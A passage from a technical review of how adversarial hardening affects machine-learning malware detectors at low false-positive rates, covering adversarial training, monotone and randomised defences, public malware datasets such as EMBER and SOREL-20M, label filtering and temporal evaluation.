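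The clean TPR is less open to this objection, because the researchers chose the network for its robustness and measured its TPR on all the malicious test files. But of all 375 networks, only 246 reached a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 0.1%, so about a third lost at least 16 percentage points. Some of these had extreme settings, such as dropping 75% of the input, so the altered files may not be the only cause. A developer who picked one setting without checking the TPR at the operating point could easily end up with a much worse detector.

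### Adversarial training for malicious packages

*One Detector Fits All*, the most recent comparison of clean, altered and live data, describes a detector for malicious Python packages. The detector uses boosted trees on several hundred features, such as counts of security-related function calls. Its developers hardened it with malicious packages disguised by encoding or splitting suspicious text, renaming things, adding useless code and rewriting function calls in equivalent forms. Their attack repeatedly altered a package and kept the changes that lowered the detector's score.

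The tests used MalwareBench, a balanced set of 3,190 malicious and 3,368 benign packages, and a live stream of 122,398 package releases collected over 80 days in late 2024 from PyPI, the main public repository for Python. All results are at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Test data | TPR without adversarial training | TPR with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench, unaltered | 95.3% | 95.6% |
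| MalwareBench, altered | 24.3% | 86.8% |
| Live releases from PyPI | 68.4% | 69.5% |

Adversarial training more than tripled the robust TPR and does not seem to have hurt performance on either set of unaltered packages. These results are compatible with the argument, because the TPR at an FPR of 1% also barely changed in the invented example. But they are evidence against a broader version of the argument, in which any hardening noticeably reduces detection at every operating point.

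The gain on live data is too small to mean much. The hardened detector found 246 of 354 malicious packages, and the original found 242. The developers had also used these live results to choose what share of the available altered packages to include in training. They tried ten shares, from 10% to 100%, and kept 20%. With each of the other nine, the detector found fewer malicious packages than it did without adversarial training. When they included all the altered packages, its TPR at a 1% FPR fell by 27 percentage points to 41.2%.

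A second live stream provides a fairer test because the developers had already settled on 20%. It contains 91,949 releases from 37 days in spring 2025, of which 216 were malicious. With the same original training data, the hardened detector found 153 of the malicious releases and the unhardened one found 147. When the developers added the first live stream to the training data of both, the detectors found 180 and 167. Adversarial training again did not visibly reduce detections at this FPR, and it may have increased them. However, the 92 packages that the final detector caught at its strictest practical setting came from only 22 attack campaigns, so one or two campaigns could account for a difference of 13 packages.

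The hardened detector improved on the original mainly by finding more obfuscated packages. In the first live stream it found 65 of these, compared with 59 for the original, but it found 181 packages that weren't obfuscated, compared with 183. The developers think it may have become too focused on obfuscation. That would be another drawback of hardening, but a difference of two packages is very weak evidence for it.

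The thresholds behind these figures may not be independent of the test data. On the first live stream, all 11 versions of the detector raised between 1,209 and 1,221 false alarms, and 1% of the benign releases is 1,220. Thresholds fixed in advance would be unlikely to produce such similar counts, so the developers probably chose them using the live results. On MalwareBench, each of the five test sets had about 674 benign packages, so an FPR of 1% corresponds to only about seven false alarms per set.

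The developers then chose different operating points for two kinds of user. PyPI's maintainers have about 20 minutes a week to review alarms, so the developers chose a target FPR of 0.1% for them. On the second live stream, this setting produced 81 false alarms in 37 days, which would take about 15 minutes a week to review at one minute per alarm. The final detector caught 42.6% of the malicious packages at this setting, compared with 83.3% at a target FPR of 1%.

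The second user was the company that ran the detector at a target FPR of 10%. That threshold had a TPR of about 90% on the PyPI data, but it flagged only 46 of the company's 1,596 package releases, a realised FPR of 2.9%. The company's packages may have been better known and less suspicious than the average upload. None of them was malicious, so the trial couldn't measure the TPR.

The paper tabulates the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% only for the hardened detector. Without the same figure for the unhardened detector, readers cannot tell whether adversarial training contributed to the drop from 83.3% to 42.6%. The loss should be largest at an FPR of 0.1% if the argument is right, and this is also the operating point the developers recommend for PyPI.

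### Detectors that cannot use evidence of benignness

Monotone detectors should also catch less malware at a fixed false-positive rate, but for a different reason. Adding content to a file can never lower its score, so harmless content can't offset suspicious content. For example, a backup program may encrypt files much as ransomware does. An ordinary detector can give it a low score because of its other contents, but a monotone detector must either keep the score high or give encryption less weight in every file. The first option requires a higher threshold to keep the false-positive rate fixed, and the second lowers malware scores.

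In 2018, Incer Romeo and colleagues proposed a monotone malware detector. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) reports that this detector resisted some attacks but detected significantly less malware. Also in 2018, Fleshman and colleagues proposed non-negative networks, whose weights can't be negative, so that added features can't lower the score.

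Gimenez and colleagues tried to reduce this loss of detection by choosing better features. A monotone model is robust only if attackers can't lower any of its features, but they can lower many of the EMBER features. For example, the share of a file's bytes that have a certain value falls when an attacker adds other bytes. The researchers therefore picked 40 features that are difficult to lower without the source code, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions.

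They also designed ERDALT, a detector that learns such features from examples of attacks. Its first layer combines the original features into new ones, and training penalises any new feature that a known attack can lower. The rest of the network is monotone. Suppose an attacker replaces calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to a variant. The count for one function falls and the count for the other rises, but their sum stays the same, so a monotone network can safely use the sum.

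Each detector was trained on 12,000 benign and 12,000 malicious files and tested on 4,611 benign files and 55,000 malicious ones from other malware families. Robustness was measured by running eight attacks on 200 detected malicious files, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack.

| Detector | Features | AUC | Malware that resisted all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
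| Monotone network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary network | 40 chosen features | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone network | 40 chosen features | 69.0% | 100% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | EMBER | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest | EMBER | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Random forest | EMBER features that no known attack lowered | 95.2% | 100% |

The monotone network with 40 features has a mathematical guarantee, provided that attackers can't lower those features. But its AUC was 21 percentage points lower than that of an ordinary network with the same features. The ordinary network also resisted every attack in the test, so the guarantee adds value only against attacks that the researchers didn't try. The drop in AUC is far larger than in the invented example, so it must involve much more than a few benign files near the threshold.

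In other rows, hardening seems to reduce detection performance much less. ERDALT had a higher AUC than the ordinary network and was more robust. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, lost only one point of AUC when the researchers removed the features that known attacks could lower. They also found that tree models stopped about 95% of attacks after adversarial training, with no loss of AUC.

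These results don't show how hardening affects the TPR at a low FPR, because the study reports only AUC. ERDALT has a higher AUC but could still have a lower TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. The test set is also too small to measure this reliably, since 0.1% of its 4,611 benign files is fewer than five.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone detector on suitably transformed features, with exactly the same verdicts. So if a fully robust detector with good detection exists, an equally good monotone one does too, and monotonicity in itself doesn't have to reduce detection.

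The theorem is of limited help in building a detector because its proof constructs the transformed features by ranking files by the robust detector's scores, which requires already having that detector. It doesn't show that an accurate robust detector exists for a given set of attacks, or how to find the right features. Still, it implies that poor results are due to the features and the training method.

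### Random deletion and moving targets

Some defences try to destroy an attacker's careful changes by randomly altering the file before classifying it. In their 2023 study, Lucas and colleagues tested a simple version that hides a random 25% of a program's executable bytes from MalConv. The displacement attack's ASR fell from 86% to 65%, but the clean TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell by 40 percentage points, from 96% to 56%. By the rough formula used above, the robust TPR rose only from 13% to 20%.

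A plausible reason for this loss is that hiding bytes also removes evidence of malice, which lowers the scores of malicious files. The argument about benign files isn't needed to explain the loss, though both effects could contribute.

RS-Del, a certified defence published by Huang and colleagues in 2023, deletes random bytes from many copies of a file and combines the verdicts. Gimenez and colleagues write that this significantly lowers accuracy, but they don't give a TPR at a fixed FPR. They add that certified guarantees cover only small changes, whereas a malware author can change any amount of a file as long as the program still works.

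A moving-target defence uses several models and keeps changing which one gives the verdict, so attackers can't rely on what they learned from earlier queries. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested several of these defences on Android and Windows data. One kind of attacker had the training data, and another could only submit files and see the verdicts. Neither knew that the defence was moving.

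Both attackers achieved high levels of evasion. The one who saw only verdicts needed at most 100 labelled queries to train substitute models, then altered malware to evade them and submitted only the files that evaded most of the substitutes. Rashid and Such report that their new attacks raised the evasion rate by up to 50% compared with earlier ones, and that attackers could sometimes discover how a defence was configured. A defence can therefore add overhead and complexity without adding much robustness.

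Moving-target defences also make the FPR harder to measure. Suppose a defence picks one of five models at random for each scan, and each model wrongly flags a different 0.1% of benign files. The FPR of a single scan is 0.1%, but if customers scan their files repeatedly, the defence will eventually flag 0.5% of them at least once. A tester who scans every benign file once would miss four-fifths of the files that the defence eventually flags.

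### The measured costs by operating point

The table brings together the main comparisons. "History" marks results from before 2025.

| FPR | Source and hardening | Detection of unaltered files, before and after | Resistance to attack, before and after | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Lucas and colleagues (2023), training on three attacks | TPR 96.1% → 91.2% | Highest average ASR 90% → 21% | History |
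| 0.1% | Lucas and colleagues (2023), appending with all budgets | TPR 96% → 17% | ASR of appending 84% → 94% | History |
| 0.1% | Lucas and colleagues (2023), hiding random bytes | TPR 96% → 56% | ASR of displacement 86% → 65% | History |
| 0.1% | Lucas and colleagues (2024), GreedyBlock | TPR 96% → 96% | Highest ASR 99% → 17% | History |
| 1% | *One Detector Fits All*, MalwareBench | TPR 95.3% → 95.6% | Robust TPR 24.3% → 86.8% | Recent |
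| 1% | *One Detector Fits All*, second live stream, original training data | TPR 68.1% → 70.8% | Not measured | Recent |
| None stated | Gimenez and colleagues, ERDALT | AUC 91.6% → 93.0% | Resisted all attacks 82% → 96% | Recent |
| None stated | Gimenez and colleagues, monotone network with 40 features | AUC 89.9% → 69.0% | Resisted all attacks 100% → 100% | Recent |

All the comparisons at an FPR of 0.1% come from one research group, one dataset and one network design. The recent studies cover other detectors but report either no FPR below 1% or only AUC. None of them gives the clean TPR of the same two detectors at both 1% and 0.1%, which would be the simplest test of whether hardening reduces clean TPR more as the FPR falls. The low-FPR part of the argument is mathematically sound but almost untested.

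The loss also varies so much within a single method that the method alone is a poor predictor of it. Adversarial training with appended bytes led to a loss of six points with a small budget and 79 with larger ones. For Python packages, adversarial training led to no loss when it used 20% of the altered examples and a loss of 27 points when it used all of them. In both cases the loss was greatest when training relied most heavily on altered files, which is consistent with the idea that hardening distorts the scores of ordinary files.

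### When the price is worth paying

Whether an operator should accept a loss depends on how much of the incoming malware attackers have altered to evade the detector. Let e be that share. The detector then catches this share of all malware:

(1 − e) × clean TPR + e × robust TPR

If hardening lowers the clean TPR by L and raises the robust TPR by G at the same FPR, it increases total detection when:

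e > L / (L + G)

For the network that Lucas and colleagues trained on three attacks, L is 4.9 percentage points and G is roughly 62, so hardening is a net gain if attackers have altered more than about 7% of the malware. Hiding random bytes has an L of 40 and a G of about six, which puts the break-even point at about 87%, and few operators could justify using it. The best GreedyBlock network had no measurable loss, so hardening would be a net gain even if attackers had altered only a very small share of the malware.

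Nobody knows e precisely, and it can change. Of the 254 malicious packages that either version of the Python detector found in the first live stream, 26% used some of the obfuscation techniques from its adversarial training. This isn't the same as e, because the attackers may have used those techniques to hide from human readers or other tools, and the count excludes packages that both versions missed. If an unhardened detector becomes common and is easy to evade, more attackers will alter their files, and a loss from hardening that was too high at first may become worth accepting.

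## What EMBER, SOREL-20M and newer datasets can measure

Measuring how much hardening lowers a classifier's detection rate at an FPR of 0.1% or below requires a large collection of labelled files. Few researchers can build their own, so most use a handful of public datasets of Windows files. The number of benign files in a dataset limits how low an FPR researchers can measure with it. What a robustness result means also depends on the rule used to label the files and on whether users get the programs themselves.

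### The main datasets

Many labels come from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products and reports which of them flag each file.

| Dataset | Period | Malicious files | Benign files | Labels | What users get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER2017 | 2017 and earlier | 400,000 | 400,000 | Malicious if more than 40 products flag the file, benign if none does | Features and fingerprints |
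| EMBER2018 | 2018 and earlier | 400,000 | 400,000 | Antivirus verdicts on VirusTotal | Features and fingerprints |
| SOREL-20M | January 2017 to April 2019 | 9.9 million | 9.5 million | Several sources, including Sophos's own | Features, plus disabled copies of the malware |
| BODMAS | August 2019 to September 2020 | 57,293 | 77,142 | Malware from a security company's database | Features, plus the malware |
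| EMBER2024 | September 2023 to December 2024 | 1.6 million | 1.6 million | Malicious if at least five unrelated products flag the file, benign if none does | Features, fingerprints and code for downloading the files |

Each of the older EMBER editions also has 300,000 unlabelled files. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the 2018 edition was meant to be harder than the first. Harang and Rudd considered EMBER nearly saturated because its baseline already had an AUC above 0.999. They also considered it too small to measure an FPR of 0.1% or below reliably. They built SOREL-20M from files seen by ReversingLabs, a threat-intelligence company. Sophos AI's *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020) explains that the labels combine external sources with the security vendor's internal ones.

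*BODMAS* (2021) added newer malware, sorted into families of related programs. Joyce and colleagues then extended EMBER to six formats: three kinds of Windows program, Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents.

The benign files in EMBER2024 and both older EMBER editions come from VirusTotal, and those in SOREL-20M come from the ReversingLabs feed. Neither source is a random sample of the files an organisation's computers receive, so an FPR measured on them may not hold for customers. The difference can be large. When Anderson and Roth ran an older detector, the Adobe Malware Classifier, on EMBER's test files, it flagged 53% of the benign ones. Other researchers had suggested that the detector's benign training files came largely from Windows itself, so it had learned to separate Windows files from everything else. Anderson and Roth note that outdated training data could also explain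 the result.

A dataset's composition can also reveal labels. *Semantic Data Representation for Explainable Windows Malware Detection Models* (2024) reports that SOREL-20M has about four ordinary programs for every shared library (a file of code that other programs load) and that barely 10% of the libraries are malicious. Since about half of all the files are malicious, roughly 60% of the ordinary programs must be. A detector can reduce its false positives on this dataset just by scoring libraries lower, which would work poorly against attackers who deliver malware as a library.

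### The lowest rate each test set can measure

The table gives the expected number of false positives in each test set. The last two columns give the lowest FPR that each set can measure to within 20%, which takes 100 expected false positives, and to within 50%, which takes 16. For BODMAS, all benign files are counted as test files.

| Test set | Benign files | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% | FPR 0.001% | Lowest FPR to ±20% | Lowest FPR to ±50% |
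|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER2017 or EMBER2018 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.016% |
| SOREL-20M | 2,834,441 | 28,344 | 2,834 | 283 | 28 | 0.0035% | 0.0006% |
| BODMAS | 77,142 | 771 | 77 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.13% | 0.021% |
| EMBER2024 | 303,000 | 3,030 | 303 | 30 | 3 | 0.033% | 0.005% |

Of these datasets, only SOREL-20M can measure an FPR of 0.01% to within ±20%, and none can measure 0.001% that precisely. The same limits apply to robust TPR, because its threshold also depends on benign files.

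The total number of benign test files in EMBER2024 combines all six formats. A detector of Windows programs can be tested on 270,000 of them, which is nearly as useful as the full set, but a detector of Linux programs can be tested on only 3,000. At an FPR of 0.1%, the Linux detector would produce three false positives.

SOREL-20M has a separate validation set for choosing the threshold. Its 1,533,579 benign files are enough for a target false-positive rate of 0.01% but barely enough for 0.001%. At the stricter target, about 15 files would exceed the threshold, and a tester who wanted 95% confidence of meeting the target could allow only eight. EMBER and EMBER2024 have only training and test sets, so the tester has to hold back some training files to choose the threshold. The tester can easily spare 300,000 of EMBER2024's 1.3 million benign training files.

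### Features without the programs

None of these datasets includes the benign programs. Copyright often protects them, and VirusTotal doesn't allow its customers to pass files on. The EMBER datasets leave out the malware as well.

A tester who has only a file's features can change the feature values but not the file itself. In a real file these values depend on each other, so appending text to a program changes its size, byte counts, entropy and text statistics together. An attack on the features could change one and leave the others alone. Even if the altered values were consistent, the tester would have no file to run and couldn't check that the malware still worked. A robustness result from features alone therefore applies to an attacker who may be stronger or weaker than a real one, because the attack can make changes that are impossible in a real file and may miss some that a real attacker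 could make.

Testers can use the fingerprints to download the original programs from VirusTotal, but a licence costs $400,000 a year, according to *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?* (Patel, Lu and colleagues, 2023). Some files are also no longer available. Ponte and colleagues could retrieve 399,992 of EMBER's 400,000 malicious programs but only 349,994 of its 400,000 benign ones. Nearly all the missing files are therefore benign, and the benign files determine the threshold. If the missing files were more or less suspicious than the rest, testing a detector without them would give it a different threshold from testing it on the full feature set.

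SOREL-20M includes 9.9 million malicious programs, which Sophos disabled by setting two header fields, the machine type and the Windows subsystem, to zero. A tester can alter these files and score the results, but can't directly check whether an alteration preserved the malicious function. Both fields are also EMBER features, so a disabled file has different features from the original even before an attack, and the tester has to correct for this.

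The missing benign programs are a bigger obstacle for detectors that read raw bytes. Harang and Rudd point out that researchers can still use the malware to compare detection rates at different thresholds. But they can't use SOREL-20M to find such a detector's FPR at any of those thresholds, so the largest test set can measure low FPRs only for detectors that use the supplied features. The project page *BODMAS Malware Dataset* describes the same arrangement, with original programs for the malware only.

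A collection of already altered programs would save testers much of this work. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, released two such sets totaling about 78,000 files. They report that 98% of the originally detected files in one set and 92% in the other evaded the EMBER model after alteration. They didn't check whether the altered files still worked, so some that evaded the model may be broken programs rather than successful attacks.

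The operating point is also unknown. Košťál and Jureček counted a file as evasive if it scored below 0.871, the threshold that gave Anderson and Roth's 2017 model an FPR below 0.1%. But they applied it to the 2018 model and acknowledge that they didn't recheck the FPR. If the 2018 model's FPR at 0.871 is above 0.1%, the threshold is too low for that target, and even more files would evade detection at the correct one. If the FPR is below 0.1%, the reported evasion rates are too high for that target. Scoring the 100,000 benign test files of EMBER2018 would show which is true, since about 100 of them should score above the correct threshold.

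### Files on which antivirus products disagree

EMBER2017's labelling rule excludes every file that between one and 40 products flagged. Anderson and Roth, who created the dataset, call the result relatively "easy". *RS-Del* (2023) tested its certified defence on VTFeed, a similarly filtered dataset that Lucas and colleagues also used. EMBER2024 excludes a much narrower range of detection counts because it labels a file malicious once five unrelated products flag it.

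Dropping disputed files makes a test easier in two ways. Malware that more than 40 products detect is probably easy for a new detector to catch too. It may score well above the threshold, so an attacker has to lower its score further than for a typical malicious file. Dropping disputed files also removes benign files that a few products wrongly flag, so, as with VTFeed, the threshold may be too low for customers' files.

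Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this filtering in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*. They studied behavioural detectors, which classify a program by a trace of its actions, such as the files it opens and the processes it starts. Researchers usually collect traces in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious programs. Kaya and colleagues also had traces recorded between January and July 2018 on the Windows computers of an antivirus vendor's customers in more than 100 countries. These came from about 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs that the vendor's earlier checks could not classify.

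The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 1% for one type of detector. The last column leaves out files that between one and 19 products flagged. These files made up 27.7% of the test programs from real computers.

| Training traces | Test traces | All files | Without disputed files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Same sandbox | 93.2% | 96.7% |
| Sandbox | Real computers | 16.7% | 22.6% |
| Real computers | Real computers | 49.5% | 66.9% |

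Leaving out disputed files raised the TPR by 17 percentage points for the detector trained and tested on real computers, with no change to the detector. The gain in the sandbox was under four points. The disputed files matter most where a detector must handle difficult programs.

Strict labelling rules are meant to reduce wrong labels, which can distort a test at a low FPR. A file that three products flag may be benign, for example. If ten of EMBER's 100,000 benign test files were really malicious, a perfect detector would flag those ten and appear to have an FPR of 0.01%. Joyce and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring a new scan of every apparently benign file at least 30 days after its first submission. For EMBER2017, Anderson and Roth checked only that no product flagged the benign files at the time of collection.

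Kaya and colleagues give an example of label noise from Roblox, a gaming platform. Six of the 19 Roblox programs in the training data counted as malware because more than five antivirus products flagged each one. None of the 29 Roblox programs in the test data counted as malware, but the detector still gave their traces an average score of 40%.

### From the sandbox to real computers

Filtering explains only a small part of the gap in the table. Kaya and colleagues tested three published designs that had reached a TPR of about 95% at an FPR of 1% on sandbox traces. On traces from real computers, the best design caught about 17% of the malware when trained on sandbox traces and about 49% when trained on traces from real computers. Better training methods raised these figures only to 22% and 52%.

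Much of the gap comes from which files reach the detector. A behavioural detector usually runs last, after signatures and static detectors have dealt with the easy cases. When the researchers matched the mix of malware families in the sandbox test to the mix on real computers, the TPR fell from 93.2% to 63.2%. EMBER and SOREL-20M also contain a broad mix of files, so results on them may overestimate the performance of a detector that receives only the files other checks leave unresolved.

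The benign files were also harder to classify. Updates to Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, made up almost 8% of the benign test programs from real computers. They make sensitive changes to the system, and the detector gave them an average score of 37%, nearly two and a half times the average for benign traces. The sandbox test set contained only two of these updates.

Detectors also learned accidental features of the sandbox. In one sandbox, a file name that seems to belong to a Chinese web browser appeared in the traces of 9% of the programs, all of them malicious. On real computers, it appeared in the traces of 0.2% of programs, all of them benign. The browser was probably installed on the sandbox machine. A detector that treats the file name as evidence that a program is malicious does well in the sandbox but raises false alarms on real computers.

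The TPR of 49% on real computers could be off by about five points by chance, because the test set had only about 400 malicious programs. The researchers also chose the best-performing models using the test data, which probably made the results slightly too good. Both effects are far too small to explain the drop from 95%. A robustness test on sandbox traces can therefore start from a clean TPR about twice as high as the same design would have in use.

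### Equal numbers of malicious and benign files

EMBER and EMBER2024 have equal numbers of malicious and benign test files, which inflates precision and F1. At an FPR of 1%, Joyce and colleagues' baseline detector has a TPR of 94.48%, which gives a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97 on their test set. With 80 benign files for every malicious one, the same detector would have a precision of 54% and an F1 of 0.69.

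The other datasets are less evenly balanced, but their proportions of malware are still far from those in typical use. Malware makes up 32% of SOREL-20M's test set and 43% of BODMAS.

### Malware that every antivirus product missed

EMBER2024 includes a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first. At least five unrelated products flagged each file in a scan at least 30 days later. The table compares results on this set with results on two other groups of malware from the same dataset. All three tests used the same 303,000 benign files. The last column shows the score expected from random guessing, which equals the share of malicious files in the test.

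| Malicious files | Number | ROC AUC | Area under precision-recall curve | Same area for random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 0.9969 | 0.9971 | 0.50 |
| 75 families absent from the training set | 2,709 | not given | 0.8992 | 0.01 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 0.9542 | 0.5722 | 0.02 |

The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.9971 on the ordinary test to 0.5722 on the challenge test, partly because the share of malware fell from half the files to 2%. The ROC AUC doesn't depend on that share, and it shows that the challenge files are also harder to tell from benign ones. On average, 4.6% of benign files score higher than a challenge file, compared with 0.3% for ordinary malware.

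Joyce and colleagues don't report a TPR for the challenge set. The ROC AUC alone is compatible with any TPR from zero to about 96% at an FPR of 1%. The precision-recall result rules out zero but doesn't determine the TPR. Since the features and the trained detector are public, anyone can calculate the challenge-set TPR at the threshold that detects 94.48% of ordinary malware, which would be much more useful to an operator than the area under either curve.

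Which detector did better on Android apps depended on the measure. On the 256 challenge apps, a detector trained only on apps had a higher ROC AUC than one trained on all six formats (0.91 compared with 0.87), but a much lower area under the precision-recall curve (0.24 compared with 0.76). The specialised detector ranked the apps better overall but evidently gave more benign apps the very highest scores, where a strict threshold would be.

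A good result on the challenge set wouldn't show that a detector resists attack. The files evaded antivirus products on a certain day, perhaps because the malware was new or because its author had tested it against those products. The set is also fixed, whereas an attacker who targets a particular model looks for changes to a file that lower that model's score, and can look again after the developers harden it. Conversely, a file altered to evade one model may be easy for another to detect, so high robustness against such files doesn't guarantee success against new malware.

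The selection rule would also label a malicious file benign if no product had flagged it by the later scan, so the dataset's malware leaves out the files that evaded detection most successfully.

### Harder tests from the same files

Keeping related malware out of the training data also makes a test harder. Nguyen and colleagues counted only 363 files in EMBER2018's test set from families that weren't in its training set, so a high TPR there mostly reflects detection of familiar malware. Patel and colleagues designed a way to build tests of a chosen difficulty from existing files.

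The researchers took 184 malware families with 10,000 files each from the public VirusShare collection, and benign files from EMBER2018. They trained a separate MalConv network on each family and measured how much of every other family it detected. They then used a search to pick ten families for training and ten others for testing, so that a network trained on any one training family would detect about the same share of each test family. This share was about 90% for easy tests, 50% for medium and 25% for hard. They built ten tests at each level and report these average accuracies.

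| Detector | Ordinary test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on EMBER features | 99.64% | 99.08% | 90.80% | 72.80% |
| MalConv | 91.14% | 85.88% | 63.81% | 44.73% |
| Model using short byte sequences | 94.87% | 79.48% | 66.06% | 58.52% |

The researchers used only MalConv to design the tests, but the tests were hard for the trees too. This suggests that some families are difficult for quite different detectors. A harder test also needs fewer files to show that one detector is better than another, because the detectors' results differ on more of the files. On the ordinary test, a better model could improve on the trees by at most 0.36 percentage points.

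Accuracy is a poor measure here, however. Each test has equal numbers of malicious and benign files, so a detector that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 50%. MalConv's 44.73% is lower, so either the network flagged a large share of the benign files or the table gives detection rates rather than accuracies.

The method also makes only the malware harder to detect. Each test has about 20,000 ordinary benign files, so an FPR of 0.1% would mean about 20 false positives. Researchers can use the tests to compare how well detectors recognise new families, but they still need a large benign test set to choose or check a strict threshold.

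### Training on some datasets and testing on others

Because these datasets share the EMBER feature format, researchers can train a detector on some of them and test it on others. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) did this in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* to see whether training on obfuscated files helps. Obfuscation disguises a program's code or contents, for example by packing it.

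They trained one group of detectors on EMBER2018 and BODMAS, and another on the same data plus ERMDS, a dataset of about 107,000 files that focuses on obfuscation. They tested both groups on SOREL-20M and two smaller datasets, TRITIUM (malware found in use in 2022) and INFERNO (custom attack tools made by security testers). The table shows the TPR of boosted trees with 384 features, trained without and with ERMDS.

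| Test data | Benign files | TPR at FPR 1% | TPR at FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out files from the training datasets | not given | 97.50% → 96.90% | 91.25% → 89.61% |
| TRITIUM | 17,785 | 96.28% → 95.96% | 81.10% → 77.54% |
| INFERNO | 1,432 | 86.47% → 86.18% | 81.91% → 45.15% |
| SOREL-20M test set | 2,834,441 | 35.46% → 6.04% | 14.78% → 0.19% |

Training on obfuscated files made the detector almost useless on SOREL-20M. At an FPR of 0.1%, it caught 0.19% of the malware, while random guessing would catch 0.1%. Other models did better, but training on obfuscated files hurt them too. At an FPR of 1%, the best detector trained without ERMDS caught 54.64% of the malware, and the best one trained with it caught 25.40%.

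The large drop on INFERNO at an FPR of 0.1% is much weaker evidence. With 1,432 benign files, this rate allows one false positive, so one or two benign files determine the threshold. Another model trained with ERMDS caught 85.75% of INFERNO's malware at the same rate. The SOREL-20M result doesn't have this weakness, because its threshold depends on more than 2,800 benign files.

The detector also failed when trained without the obfuscated files, catching only 9.36% of the malware in ERMDS at an FPR of 1%. A developer who tested only on held-out files would have missed both failures, because the TPR there was about 97% in both cases.

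Vieira and colleagues think the drop occurred because the files in ERMDS differ too much from those in the other datasets. That is plausible, but adding ERMDS also changed how the researchers scaled the features and which 384 features they kept, and the published results don't separate these effects. The files in SOREL-20M are older than those in BODMAS and ERMDS, so malware becoming more advanced over time can't explain the drop.

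F1 can be high even when a detector misses most malware at a low FPR. The detector trained without ERMDS had an F1 of 83.5% on SOREL-20M, at a threshold chosen to maximise F1, but caught only about a third of the malware at an FPR of 1%. The study also doesn't report the FPR on SOREL-20M at a threshold chosen on the training datasets. An operator who moved the detector to new data without changing its threshold would get that rate, not the 1% or 0.1% in the table.

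## Testing on data later than the training data

A detector learns from files that already exist and then has to classify files that appear later. In many published tests, researchers ignore this order. They pool files from all dates and pick the test files at random, so the detector trains on files closely related to the test files.

Most malware belongs to families of related programs. In ten-fold cross-validation, a common form of random test, researchers train on 90% of the files, test on the other 10%, and repeat this until every file has been tested. If a malicious test file has three relatives in the collection, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of them is in the training set. In real use, the first file of a new family has no relatives in the training set. A random split can also put one version of a benign program in the training set and the next version in the test set.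 Random splits can therefore overstate the TPR and understate the FPR.

A temporal split, in which every test file is later than every training file, avoids this. It also exposes the detector to concept drift, the gradual change in malicious and benign files that makes a trained detector less accurate.

### TESSERACT's three conditions

Correct dates alone don't make a test realistic. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three conditions for tests of malware detectors:

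1. Every training file is earlier than every test file.
2. Within each test period, the malicious and benign files come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test is close to the share in real use.

The second condition stops a detector from using age as a clue. If the benign apps in a test are newer than the malicious ones, a detector can separate them by looking for functions that Android introduced in between. Breaking this condition raised the F1 of the Android detector Drebin from 0.58 to 0.77. But in the extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), breaking it lowered Drebin's F1 from 0.47 to 0.30.

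Breaking the third condition can hide drift completely. Pendlebury and colleagues estimated that about 10% of Android apps are malicious. When they used 90% malware in both training and testing, two detectors had F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.96 on later apps. Flagging every app in that test would give an F1 of 0.95. The third condition matters for F1 and precision, but not for TPR and FPR.

### Area Under Time

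To summarise how a detector performs as its training data age, Pendlebury and colleagues divide the test into periods, usually months, and calculate a score f for each. Area Under Time (AUT) is the area under the line that connects these scores, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1. For N periods:

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × the sum of (f(k) + f(k + 1)) / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

Suppose a detector has monthly F1 scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.55, and the mean of these is the AUT, 0.72. This is slightly higher than the ordinary mean of 0.70 because the first and last months count half as much as the others.

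The same four scores in reverse order also give 0.72, so AUT doesn't show whether a detector is getting worse. It also weights every month equally, even months with few files. But f can be any measure, not just F1, so testers can use the TPR at a frozen threshold.

### How far earlier results fell

Pendlebury and colleagues tested published detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, and Kan and colleagues extended the data to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. Both trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and did not update them afterward. The detectors included MaMaDroid, which uses the order in which an app's functions call each other, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features.

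| Detector | Later test period | F1 in cross-validation | AUT of F1 on later apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 2015–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 2015–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin | 2015–2018 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| DeepDrebin | 2015–2018 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

Drebin's AUT in the longer test was 0.72 for the first year, 0.51 for the second and 0.39 for each of the last two. Over all four years, Drebin and the neural network were about equally durable, although the neural network had seemed more durable after two years.

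Drebin and MaMaDroid ran at different operating points, which makes them harder to compare. Over two years, Drebin raised 965 false alarms and MaMaDroid raised 274.

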